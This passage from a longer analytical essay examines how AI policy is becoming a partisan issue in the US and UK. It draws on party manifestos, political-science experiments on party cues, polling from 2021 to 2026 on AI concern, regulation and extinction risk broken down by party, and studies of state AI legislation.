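| Liberal Democrats | Regulation within EU and international frameworks; a say for citizens in how society adopts AI |
| Greens | Regulation within EU and international frameworks; attention to ethics and the effect on working life |
| Reform UK | Nothing |

The 2019 manifestos had barely mentioned AI. Tucker welcomed the variety because it gave voters an important choice, and because he thought public debate about AI had become too narrow. He admitted that few people would treat AI as their priority. He was also glad that "the earlier panic around AI seems to be subsiding", so he was not really recommending that parties compete over extinction risk.

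Labour's pledge came closest to addressing extinction risk, since it concerned the most powerful models. Labour won a huge majority but had not introduced the promised law a year later. British governments face no filibuster or presidential veto, so Labour could have passed it quickly. A distinct manifesto gives voters promises to hold a party to, but they can do so only at the next election, if they remember them.

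The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a broader case for conflict. Farrell summarises it in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, where he complains that many people in AI want democracy without the politics. His main example is OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals. The company wanted a representative group to discuss how AI should behave, such as whether it should criticise public figures. It didn't ask them who should decide when to release a new model or who should get the money, and it didn't promise to follow their advice.

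Groups like this are often called minipublics. Their organisers choose members at random so that the group resembles the whole population. Farrell objects that nobody has authorised the members to act for anyone else. If the public dislikes their conclusions, it can't vote them out, and the group has probably disbanded already. Elected politicians are often less thoughtful than minipublic members, but voters can remove them.

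Farrell and Han defend conflict between organised groups of any kind, not just parties. Their argument could equally support a fight among unions, churches, companies and safety campaigners that never follows party lines. Such fights can also take a long time. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how doctors, patients and donors' families argued over a formula for allocating kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. They took about ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. That would be too slow if dangerous AI arrives within the next few years.

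### What a vote can express

A party choice lets voters express a view on AI only if some of them care enough about AI to act on it. Suppose Party A and Party B have 50 voters each, and 35 voters in each party want AI rules. If both parties reject the rules, those 70 supporters will get no rules whether they vote for A, vote for B or stay at home, and neither party will lose power over it.

Party A then promises the rules. The 35 people in Party A who support them were going to vote for it anyway. The 35 supporters of the rules in Party B now have a choice, but AI isn't the only issue. One of them might score the parties on everything that matters to her, and prefer A by three points on AI but B by five points on taxes, abortion and immigration combined. She would vote for B again, and her vote would help to defeat the rules she wants. She would switch only if she preferred A by more than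 five points on AI.

The result therefore depends on the few voters who put AI first:

| | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties reject AI rules | 50 | 50 |
| A promises rules, but nobody puts AI first | 50 | 50 |
| A promises rules; it gains 4 supporters of rules from B and loses 1 opponent | 53 | 47 |
| A promises rules; it gains 1 supporter of rules from B and loses 4 opponents | 47 | 53 |

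In the last row, 70 out of 100 voters want AI rules, but the party that promised them loses because the opponents, though fewer, care more. This could easily happen if the opponents' income depends on AI and the supporters mention the issue only when a pollster asks. Many American voters also trust neither party on AI, so a promise alone might not win their votes.

A victory would be hard to interpret too. After winning 53 to 47, Party A could claim that the country had endorsed its whole programme, even though most of its voters chose it for reasons other than AI policy. A party is just as likely to lose because of a recession and conclude that its AI policy was unpopular.

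Party competition can still give voters the policy they want when few of them switch parties. If Party B loses by six votes and thinks AI was the reason, it may promise the rules too. Voters would again have no choice on AI, but both parties would be offering what 70 of them want. This is the best outcome for someone who wants a lasting law, and the parties would have reached agreement by competing. But it requires Party B to copy the policy instead of attacking it, which Republicans mostly did not do on climate change.

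### Whether clear positions improve voters' judgement

The argument for choice assumes that people judge better when the parties disagree openly. Matthew Levendusky tested part of this in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (2010). In his experiment, some participants saw Democratic and Republican politicians far apart on several policy questions, and others saw them closer together. Those who saw the parties far apart were more likely to take their own party's side, so their answers were more consistent with one another. Levendusky counts this as a benefit of polarisation. A person with consistent views can more easily find a party to represent them, and can tell when it has let them down.

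But consistent views may still be poorly founded. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) ran two survey experiments that also tested whether people respond to good arguments. One was about drilling for oil and gas, and the other was about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some people who had come to the United States illegally as children.

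Participants read arguments for and against the proposal. The researchers varied the strength of these arguments, so that some people saw a strong case on one side and a weak one on the other. They also varied what people learned about the parties. One group learned nothing, a second learned which side each party tended to take and that the parties were not very far apart, and a third learned the same positions but was told that the parties were far apart and united.

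Participants who had not heard that the parties were polarised generally moved towards the side with the stronger argument. Those who had heard it tended to follow their party, even when the other side had the stronger argument. Hearing about polarisation also made people more confident in the opinions they reached by following their party.

These findings are largely consistent with Levendusky's. In both studies, people followed their party more closely when the parties were far apart. Levendusky measured how consistent their opinions were with one another, while Druckman and colleagues also measured how much good arguments influenced them. Neither study was about AI, and both observed people's reactions over minutes rather than years.

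Defenders of partisanship can answer that the parties also took different sides in the milder version of the Druckman experiment, and participants still listened to the arguments. Parties could therefore give voters a choice on AI without ruining their judgement, provided they didn't seem too far apart or too united. This reply suits Rosenblum, who needs only rival positions, but it is awkward for the 1950 committee, which wanted parties united enough to carry out a programme. The participants who ignored good arguments had been told that the parties were united.

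Another reply is that following a party can be worth some loss of independence. *Political Commitment and the Value of Partisanship* (2016) calls this "a necessary trade-off" for anyone who values political commitment, because people who act together over many years achieve more than people who reconsider everything alone. A campaign for an AI treaty might need that persistence. But the trade-off is only worthwhile if the party has chosen the right goal, and loyal supporters will find it hard to notice if it hasn't.

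Some political scientists also deny that following a party shows bias. Someone who has found a party trustworthy on other matters may reasonably take its word on AI, much as a patient takes a doctor's. Williams (2025), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, thinks the usual answers to this argument fail, but he still defends the idea that loyalty can bias people. The comparison with a doctor also has limits, since a doctor has studied medicine, while a party leader may have chosen a position on AI because of a donor, a rival or an opinion poll.

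The doctrine of responsible party government treats an election as the voters' judgement on what the parties propose. Voters' trust in their party is a problem for this doctrine, even when the trust is reasonable. If people support AI rules because their party does, the election result reflects how many people belong to that party more than whether they have considered the rules and want them.

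## How far voters have split by party

American voters have begun to split by party over AI, but the size of the split depends on the question. Democrats are now a little more worried about AI than Republicans, who used to be the more worried party. Large majorities in both parties want safety rules. They disagree much more about whether the government has already done enough, how fast companies should go, and whether the United States should work with other countries. Few pollsters have asked about human extinction and reported the answers by party.

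### Concern about AI since 2021

The most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. Every year since 2021, it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

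| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans higher by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans higher by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans higher by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans higher by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats higher by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats higher by 7 points |

The gap between the parties has reversed, and at 7 points it is half as wide as it was in 2021. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in 2025, or roughly 2,400 for each party. With samples of that size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about three points, or slightly more after weighting, so the 2025 result was a statistical tie. If the 2026 survey was about as large, the 7-point gap probably reflects a real difference that has appeared since 2025.

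The table shows that concern rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between them hardly changed. Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure was 52 percent in both years and does not show the growing split.

In those three years the gap between the parties swung by 20 points, from 13 in one direction to 7 in the other. The gap on whether global warming had begun took eleven years to grow by 30 points. The present gap on AI is small, but it has moved more than twice as fast as the climate gap did. About two-thirds of the swing only closed the old gap, however, and it may not continue.

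### Which voters moved

Concern rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026 among liberal Democrats, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderates in either party, or among the smaller groups of conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans.

In 2023, liberal Democrats were almost exactly as concerned about AI as Democrats overall, but they are now more concerned. A Fox News survey of registered voters in December 2025, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found a similar shift. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, and by 13 points among liberals.

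Few of the Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned about AI became mainly excited. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31 to 40 percent, while the share who were mainly excited rose from 9 to 10 percent. Only 9 percent of Democrats are mainly excited, down from 21 percent in 2021. So when a Democrat and a Republican disagree about AI, the Democrat is typically worried and the Republican has mixed feelings.

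Voters have not polarised over AI in the strict sense, since the middle has not shrunk. In 2023, 52 percent of people nationally were more concerned than excited about AI, 36 percent had mixed feelings and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2026 the figures were 52, 37 and 9 percent. The overall spread of opinion is almost the same, but concern has risen in one party and fallen in the other.

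The party gap in expectations about jobs has also reversed, though in this case nearly all the change was among Democrats. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats said so.

### Rules in principle and the government's record

Voters of both parties overwhelmingly support AI safety rules when pollsters describe the rules in general terms. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, surveyed likely voters in June 2026. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, reports how many supported each proposal:

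| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% |
| Companies should not build AI until it is controllable | 84% | 83% |
| Regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |

Five days after AIPI finished its survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania began asking 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said too little. This 22-point gap is more than four times the gap on guardrails.

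The two results are compatible. Only 8 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had regulated AI too much. The parties differed because 31 percent of Republicans, but only 12 percent of Democrats, thought it had done about the right amount. A Republican who wants guardrails may believe that Trump has already provided them. Annenberg's question therefore partly measured what people think of the present government, while AIPI's question about guardrails mostly did not.

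Republicans and Democrats differ on whom they trust to regulate AI. In a Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Most people in both parties distrusted China.

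Pew asked these questions in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports a Fox News poll from May 2023, when Biden was president, in which 59 percent of Republicans were not confident that the federal government could regulate AI. The two polls asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but Republicans seem to trust the government more on AI when a Republican is president. If so, the next presidential election could reverse the gap in trust between the parties without any change in voters' views of AI itself.

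In an April 2025 poll by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the parties as "of one mind" and reports that party made no significant difference after controlling for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology.

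But a 12-point gap is wider than any in Pew's series after 2023. Controlling for ideology also removes much of the party difference that sorting produces. If liberals want strict regulation and conservatives don't, and most liberals are Democrats, the parties will disagree about it. Comparing Democrats and Republicans with the same ideology will then show little difference, but most Democrats and Republicans don't have the same ideology.

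### Why the polls disagree

AIPI has a stake in its poll results. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes it as a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, and it benefits from telling politicians that voters of both parties agree with it. But Fox News, which has no such aim, got nearly the same result in May 2026 from a survey run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. AIPI's sponsorship therefore can't be the main reason its polls show small gaps between the parties.

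The wording probably matters more. An off switch seems to have no drawbacks, and few people would say they want a machine that nobody can turn off, but a pause in AI development has an obvious drawback. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that when Politico and the research firm Public First asked about a pause in September 2026, 58 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were in favour. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44 percent in favour and 40 percent wanting development to continue.

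Voters don't always split by party when a question mentions a downside of caution. In June 2024 AIPI offered voters a choice between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible so that America would be first to get extremely powerful AI. In each party, 75 percent of voters chose the careful approach. But AIPI had described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would appeal to Republicans who care about national security. The poll also came before Trump returned to office, and voters had heard less from him about AI by then.

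Democrats and Republicans differ more over the speed of AI development than over whether AI worries them. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. One Republican interviewed for the article, Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, feared that people would overuse AI and become lazy, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries such as China, which is a reason to accept fast development despite worries about AI.

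Small samples can hide a gap between the parties or create one. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, including only 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. When about 80 percent of both groups give the same answer, chance alone can produce a difference of about six points between groups of that size. The true gap on guardrails, which the poll put at 5 points, could therefore be anywhere from zero to about ten. The results are good evidence that most Republicans want guardrails, but they don't measure the difference between the parties precisely.

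Pollsters also sort people into parties differently. AIPI classed 305 of its voters, about 30 percent, as independents. Annenberg counted people who lean towards a party as belonging to it, so only 157 of its 1,320 respondents, about 12 percent, were independents. This difference doesn't explain why Annenberg found the larger gap. People who call themselves Democrats or Republicans outright are usually more partisan than those who only lean, so AIPI's method should, if anything, have produced a larger gap.

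The September 2026 polls came during an unusually intense argument about AI. Politico's pollsters, for example, began interviewing on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development. Pew and Annenberg did their surveys in the summer, before all this. The wider gaps in September may be the start of a lasting division or a reaction to two weeks of news.

### Jobs, the environment, companies and other countries

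Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about nearly every effect of AI that Annenberg asked about, but the gap is much larger for some effects than for others. The table shows the percentage who, in June and July 2026, expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
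| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |

The same share of each party, 57 percent, told Annenberg in the spring that AI would be good for medical research.

The party gap is widest on the environment, which divided the parties long before AI did. The polling company YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked about technology in general in February and March 2026. Three-quarters of Democrats were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. On discrimination, the shares were 70 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans. Republicans were more concerned about the effect on moral values, by 75 percent to 63 percent. Much of the party gap on particular harms from AI may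 therefore reflect existing differences over these issues, and have little to do with AI itself.

Data centres are an exception, because Republicans turned against them at about the same time as Democrats. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. By the summer, only 19 percent of Republicans supported them. The Associated Press found about 60 percent support for limits on new data centres regardless of party, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Republicans and Democrats in Congress were far apart on the subject, further than their voters were.

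Relative to Democrats, Republicans have also grown warmer towards most AI companies. The Harris Poll scores the reputations of 100 well-known American companies every year. In 2024 OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but by May 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had infuriated the administration by refusing to let it use AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. These gaps are measured in points on a reputation score, so they are not directly comparable with percentages of voters.

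For anyone who wants a treaty on AI, the most important disagreement between the parties is over whether to work with other countries. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Most rules that interest voters, such as testing or protection for children, could work in one country, but a worldwide halt to superintelligence would need other countries to take part. Supporters of a halt can fairly say that Republicans want AI kept under control, but most Republicans reject the cooperation it would require.

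### Extinction

Pollsters have asked about extinction much less often than about AI in general.

The newest poll with party figures, by Politico and Public First in September 2026, asked 2,064 adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Seventeen percent of both Harris voters and Trump voters thought it would almost certainly happen. Another 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters saw a significant risk, and 29 and 27 percent a moderate one. In total, 72 percent of Harris voters and 61 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze, a conservative news site, emphasised how close the two sides were, which is true of the most pessimistic answer but less so of the totals.

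In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth." Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

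The parties' voters were in a different order in older polls. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Gizmodo, people who had voted for Trump in 2020 were more likely than Biden voters to think AI threatens humanity. In a YouGov poll for AIPI that July, about three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The University of Massachusetts researchers asked a similar question in 2025, and YouGov asked about the end of the human race again in early 2026, but about "a technology" rather than AI.

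| Date | View | Democrats or the left | Republicans or the right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters | Left higher by 11 points |
| 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | Left higher by 17 points |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | Left higher by 9 points |
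| April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% of Democrats | 53% of Republicans | Left higher by 7 points |
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% of Democrats | About 75% of Republicans | About 0 |
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | Right higher by 3 points |
| May 2023 | AI threatens humanity | 60% of Biden voters | 70% of Trump voters | Right higher by 10 points |

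In 2023 the right was at least as worried about extinction from AI as the left, but in every later poll the left was more worried. In Pew's polls on AI in general, the more worried side switched at about the same time, which makes it more likely that the change on extinction is real.

The size of the present gap is much less certain. Pew has asked one question about AI in general six times, defining the parties the same way each time. In the table on extinction, only YouGov's question about AI ending humanity appears twice, and those figures are for liberals and conservatives rather than Democrats and Republicans, so they leave out moderate Democrats, for example. The other polls used different wording, and some divided people by party while others used their last vote, so differences between their gaps don't show a trend.

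Polls taken in the same week can give opposite impressions of how far voters have split by party over AI's dangers. In a YouGov survey of 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported the survey, concluded that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". But in another YouGov survey, which began on 18 September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

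The second survey's 24-point gap is the largest in any of these polls on the dangers of AI, but it compares only people who chose the strongest answer. The 29 percent excludes any Republicans who thought the risks were serious but not very serious. "The risks of AI" could also mean job losses or fraud. CBS News described people's general outlook, including their hopes for medicine and their wish to stay ahead of China. Neither result measures how many people in each party expect extinction.

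Polls that ask about concern also don't directly measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who thinks it quite likely may have stopped worrying. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 27 percent said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Most of the party figures measure concern or some degree of threat, so a gap between the parties on those questions may not mean an equal gap in what their voters expect to happen.

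Most people also don't treat extinction as an urgent political matter. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. Such weakly held opinions could change quickly once party leaders begin to disagree about the risk.

### How much a person's view reveals about their party

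A simple way to compare these gaps is by how often someone could correctly guess a voter's party from the voter's view on AI. If there are equally many Democrats and Republicans, and a voter picks an answer that is more common among Democrats, the best guess is that the voter is a Democrat. The chance of being right is the percentage of Democrats who gave that answer divided by the sum of the two parties' percentages. For Pew's 2026 question, that is 56 ÷ (56 + 49), or 53 percent, barely better than a coin toss.

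| What the person thinks | Chance that they are a Democrat |
|---|---|
| AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 51% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 53% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% |
| The US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries | 60% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 65% |
| The effects of global warming have begun | 75% |

Voters have not split by party over whether they support AI safety rules in principle, but they have split noticeably over the government's record and international cooperation. General unease about AI has only begun to divide them, and it predicted party better in 2021, when guessing that an uneasy voter was Republican would have been right 59 percent of the time. Guessing party from views on extinction is right 54 percent of the time, according to the Politico figures, about the same as for general unease now.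 Guessing from views on global warming is right three times out of four, far more often than for any of these views on AI. The figure for AI's risks comes from one survey taken in an exceptional month.

### People who changed their minds or their party

Pew's percentages can't show whether Republicans became less concerned or concerned people stopped being Republicans. If each party had 100 voters, 59 Republicans and 46 Democrats would have been concerned in 2023. If ten concerned Republicans then swapped parties with ten unconcerned Democrats, 49 Republicans and 56 Democrats would be concerned, as Pew found in 2026, without anyone changing their mind about AI.

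Party switching is unlikely to explain the whole change. A tenth of each party would have had to switch sides in three years, and almost nobody chooses a party because of AI. But people who changed party over prices or immigration may have taken their views on AI with them, so switching could explain part of it. New voters may explain a little more. Axios suggests that the growing worry among Democrats partly reflects young people, who lean left and fear losing entry-level jobs. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60. But Fox News found that 69 percent of voters under 30 thought regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of voters over 65, so age can't explain every party difference.

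To separate these explanations, researchers have to interview the same people more than once. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Among them, opposition to new data centres rose by 12.5 points, about the same as the rise between the two full surveys. Because the same people answered both times, the increase came from people who changed their minds. Republican opposition rose by 15 points in those four months, so many of those people must have been Republicans. The belief that the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points among the people interviewed twice, which is small enough to be due to chance.

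Individuals also changed their answers a good deal. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between people's first and second answers on AI's expected effect on the country, and 0.55 on data centres, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Many people evidently don't yet have a settled opinion. Annenberg didn't ask them about extinction, so it remains unknown how many of the liberals who now fear it had dismissed the idea in 2023.

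## What turns a new issue into a party issue

In 2023, Americans who worried about AI were more likely to be Republicans, but by 2026 they were more likely to be Democrats. There are four main explanations for a change like this. AI may have become tied to older party disputes, such as those over racial discrimination and the size of government. Voters may have adopted their party leaders' views. People may disagree along party lines about who will gain or lose from AI. Or people may worry more about AI when the other party is in power.

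More than one of these explanations could be true, but they have different implications for preventing a split. Careful wording might keep AI out of an old dispute, for example, but it would do little about a president who tells his supporters that the danger is a hoax.

### Old disputes

A state legislator who has never thought about AI may still have to vote on it next week. If a bill sounds like a bill about race or red tape, she already knows what her party thinks. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022, when few politicians had a fixed position on the technology. They identify four "triggers" that can set the parties against each other:

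- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators of both parties disliked secret software, but they divided over whether software was racist.
- **The policy tool.** A duty to tell people about AI is less divisive than a rule that gives the government more power over companies.
- **The people who take part.** A fight between civil rights groups and business lobbyists follows familiar party lines. Testimony from academics often doesn't.
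- **The policy subsystem.** This means the officials, pressure groups and experts who regularly deal with one subject, such as policing or insurance. Some subjects already divide the parties.

AI can fall under many subjects, so a bill's supporters have some choice about which one to choose for it. A bill on facial recognition, for example, could be treated as policing, education or privacy. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the most favourable subject "subsystem shopping".

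In Idaho in 2019, for example, a Republican representative named Chaney proposed a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill would have required proof that such software was free of bias. His supporters told a House committee that the software could let racial bias into the courts. Another representative disputed that this bias existed. A spokesman for the state's defence lawyers also opposed the bill, arguing that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, while bias in software was only a theoretical problem.

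Chaney's side then changed its argument to focus on transparency. Chaney said his main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for bail insurance companies, said transparency was the most important part of the bill, and that academics could look for bias once they could see inside the software. Clayton also had a commercial reason to want a law, because his members would lose business if judges relied on software to release more people without bail. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested when a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

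The bill narrowly got through the committee. Its supporters then dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased, but kept a rule that anyone could inspect the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets. This shifted the bill's focus from racism in criminal justice to secret software in government, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

Four other bills, two from Illinois and two from Colorado, show the same triggers:

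| Bill | What it did | Who spoke at the hearings | The vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews | Nobody in committee | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers who use AI report the race of applicants and recruits | Not a major factor | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
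| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Twelve civil rights and consumer groups against the insurance industry; no academics | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused the purchase of facial recognition by police and public schools | Six academics in favour; two witnesses against | Some Republicans in favour |

Colorado's pause on facial recognition was stricter than its insurance law but divided the parties less, so strictness alone doesn't explain the votes. The two bills also differed in their subject, their witnesses and the businesses they affected, and it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that became law. If party conflict kept other AI bills from passing, their cases would make cooperation look easier than it was.

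Their survey of legislators is weaker evidence. Starting in December 2021, they emailed 7,355 state legislators and got 129 replies, about 2 percent. Sixty-five percent of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. However, only about 43 respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of up to about 18 points could easily be due to chance, so the survey could have missed a substantial disagreement.

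A few gaps between Democrats and Republicans were unlikely to be due to chance. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser kinds of oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits. For driverless cars, which had no history as a party issue, the figures were 28 percent and 31 percent.

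None of this research dealt with human extinction, but it gives some reason to hope that legislators could cooperate on that risk. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators cooperated more easily when AI seemed to create a new problem than when it seemed to make an old one worse. Losing control of a machine is a very new political problem, and neither party has a traditional view of it.

Campaigners may find it easier to keep the parties together on the danger of AI than on what to do about it. A licensing agency would revive the argument about the size of government, and a halt to data centres would bring in the one about the environment. A treaty would give a role to international bodies, and the Republicans in the survey were much less interested than the Democrats in hearing from them.

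Idaho also shows that parties can reach agreement by settling for a weak law. People who feared racial bias got a law that let them look for it but did not require anybody to remove it. Jacobson and colleagues warn that votes like this may reflect a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a mild rule to avoid a stricter one and Democrats accept it as a first step. A law requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans could pass for the same reasons. The parties would then disagree as soon as somebody proposed to stop a company from building something.

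### Leaders' signals

Republican leaders mostly take conservative positions and their supporters mostly agree, so it is hard to tell whether the supporters are following their leaders or their own principles. Trump gave researchers an unusual chance to find out because he had made both liberal and conservative statements about policy. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one.

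Many people in both groups moved towards whatever position they heard was Trump's, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from the researchers' university. Those most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. The last group is surprising, since someone with firm conservative principles should have resisted the liberal policies. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty shapes opinion more than ideology does.

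If AI works the same way, many Republicans would follow Trump in supporting regulation as readily as they follow him in opposing it. Prevention would then depend on persuading Trump or his successor as party leader. Josh Hawley's warnings would help much less, because he doesn't have the same following.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tells voters where the parties stand on AI policy and measures whether they follow. The closest one, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), told participants about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately. In a sample of 1,477 people who on average liked Republicans much better than Democrats, 41 percent said yes. But learning that a party's candidates have misused AI is quite different from learning which AI policies the party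 supports.

Wang (2026) registered a plan for another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, with 600 to 800 participants and an end date of 1 November. Participants are asked to think about the economic or cultural group they belong to before answering questions about AI, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of a party cue either.

A leader's influence also has limits. Many Republicans turned against nearby data centres in 2026, although Trump strongly favoured building them. They evidently formed their own opinions about their electricity bills.

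*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, a follow-up to Barber and Pope's experiment, may explain the difference. Republicans in the study were less willing to accept a liberal position from Trump on issues they considered important, but more willing to follow him on those issues when he took the usual conservative position. Few Americans yet rank AI among their most important issues, so a president could probably still change many Republicans' minds about it. That will get harder if AI comes to matter more to them and opposition to AI rules becomes the standard conservative position.

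Pew finished its 2026 survey before Trump called warnings about AI a hoax that September, so his posts can't have caused the fall in Republican concern that Pew measured. His earlier decisions, such as repealing Biden's order on AI, may have contributed, but Republican concern had started to fall by 2024, when Biden was still president.

Party differences over regulation are older still. In a survey of American local officials in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported AI regulation more strongly and more consistently than Republicans. Republicans moved towards majority support between the two years, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known, although no Republican leader was asking them to. Officials seem able to react to the technology itself, at least while their leaders say little about it.

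### Beliefs about winners and losers

People might also divide over AI because they expect it to help some groups and hurt others. A voter who thinks AI will make workers more productive and goods cheaper has much less reason to slow it down than one who thinks companies will use it to sack people and overcharge customers.

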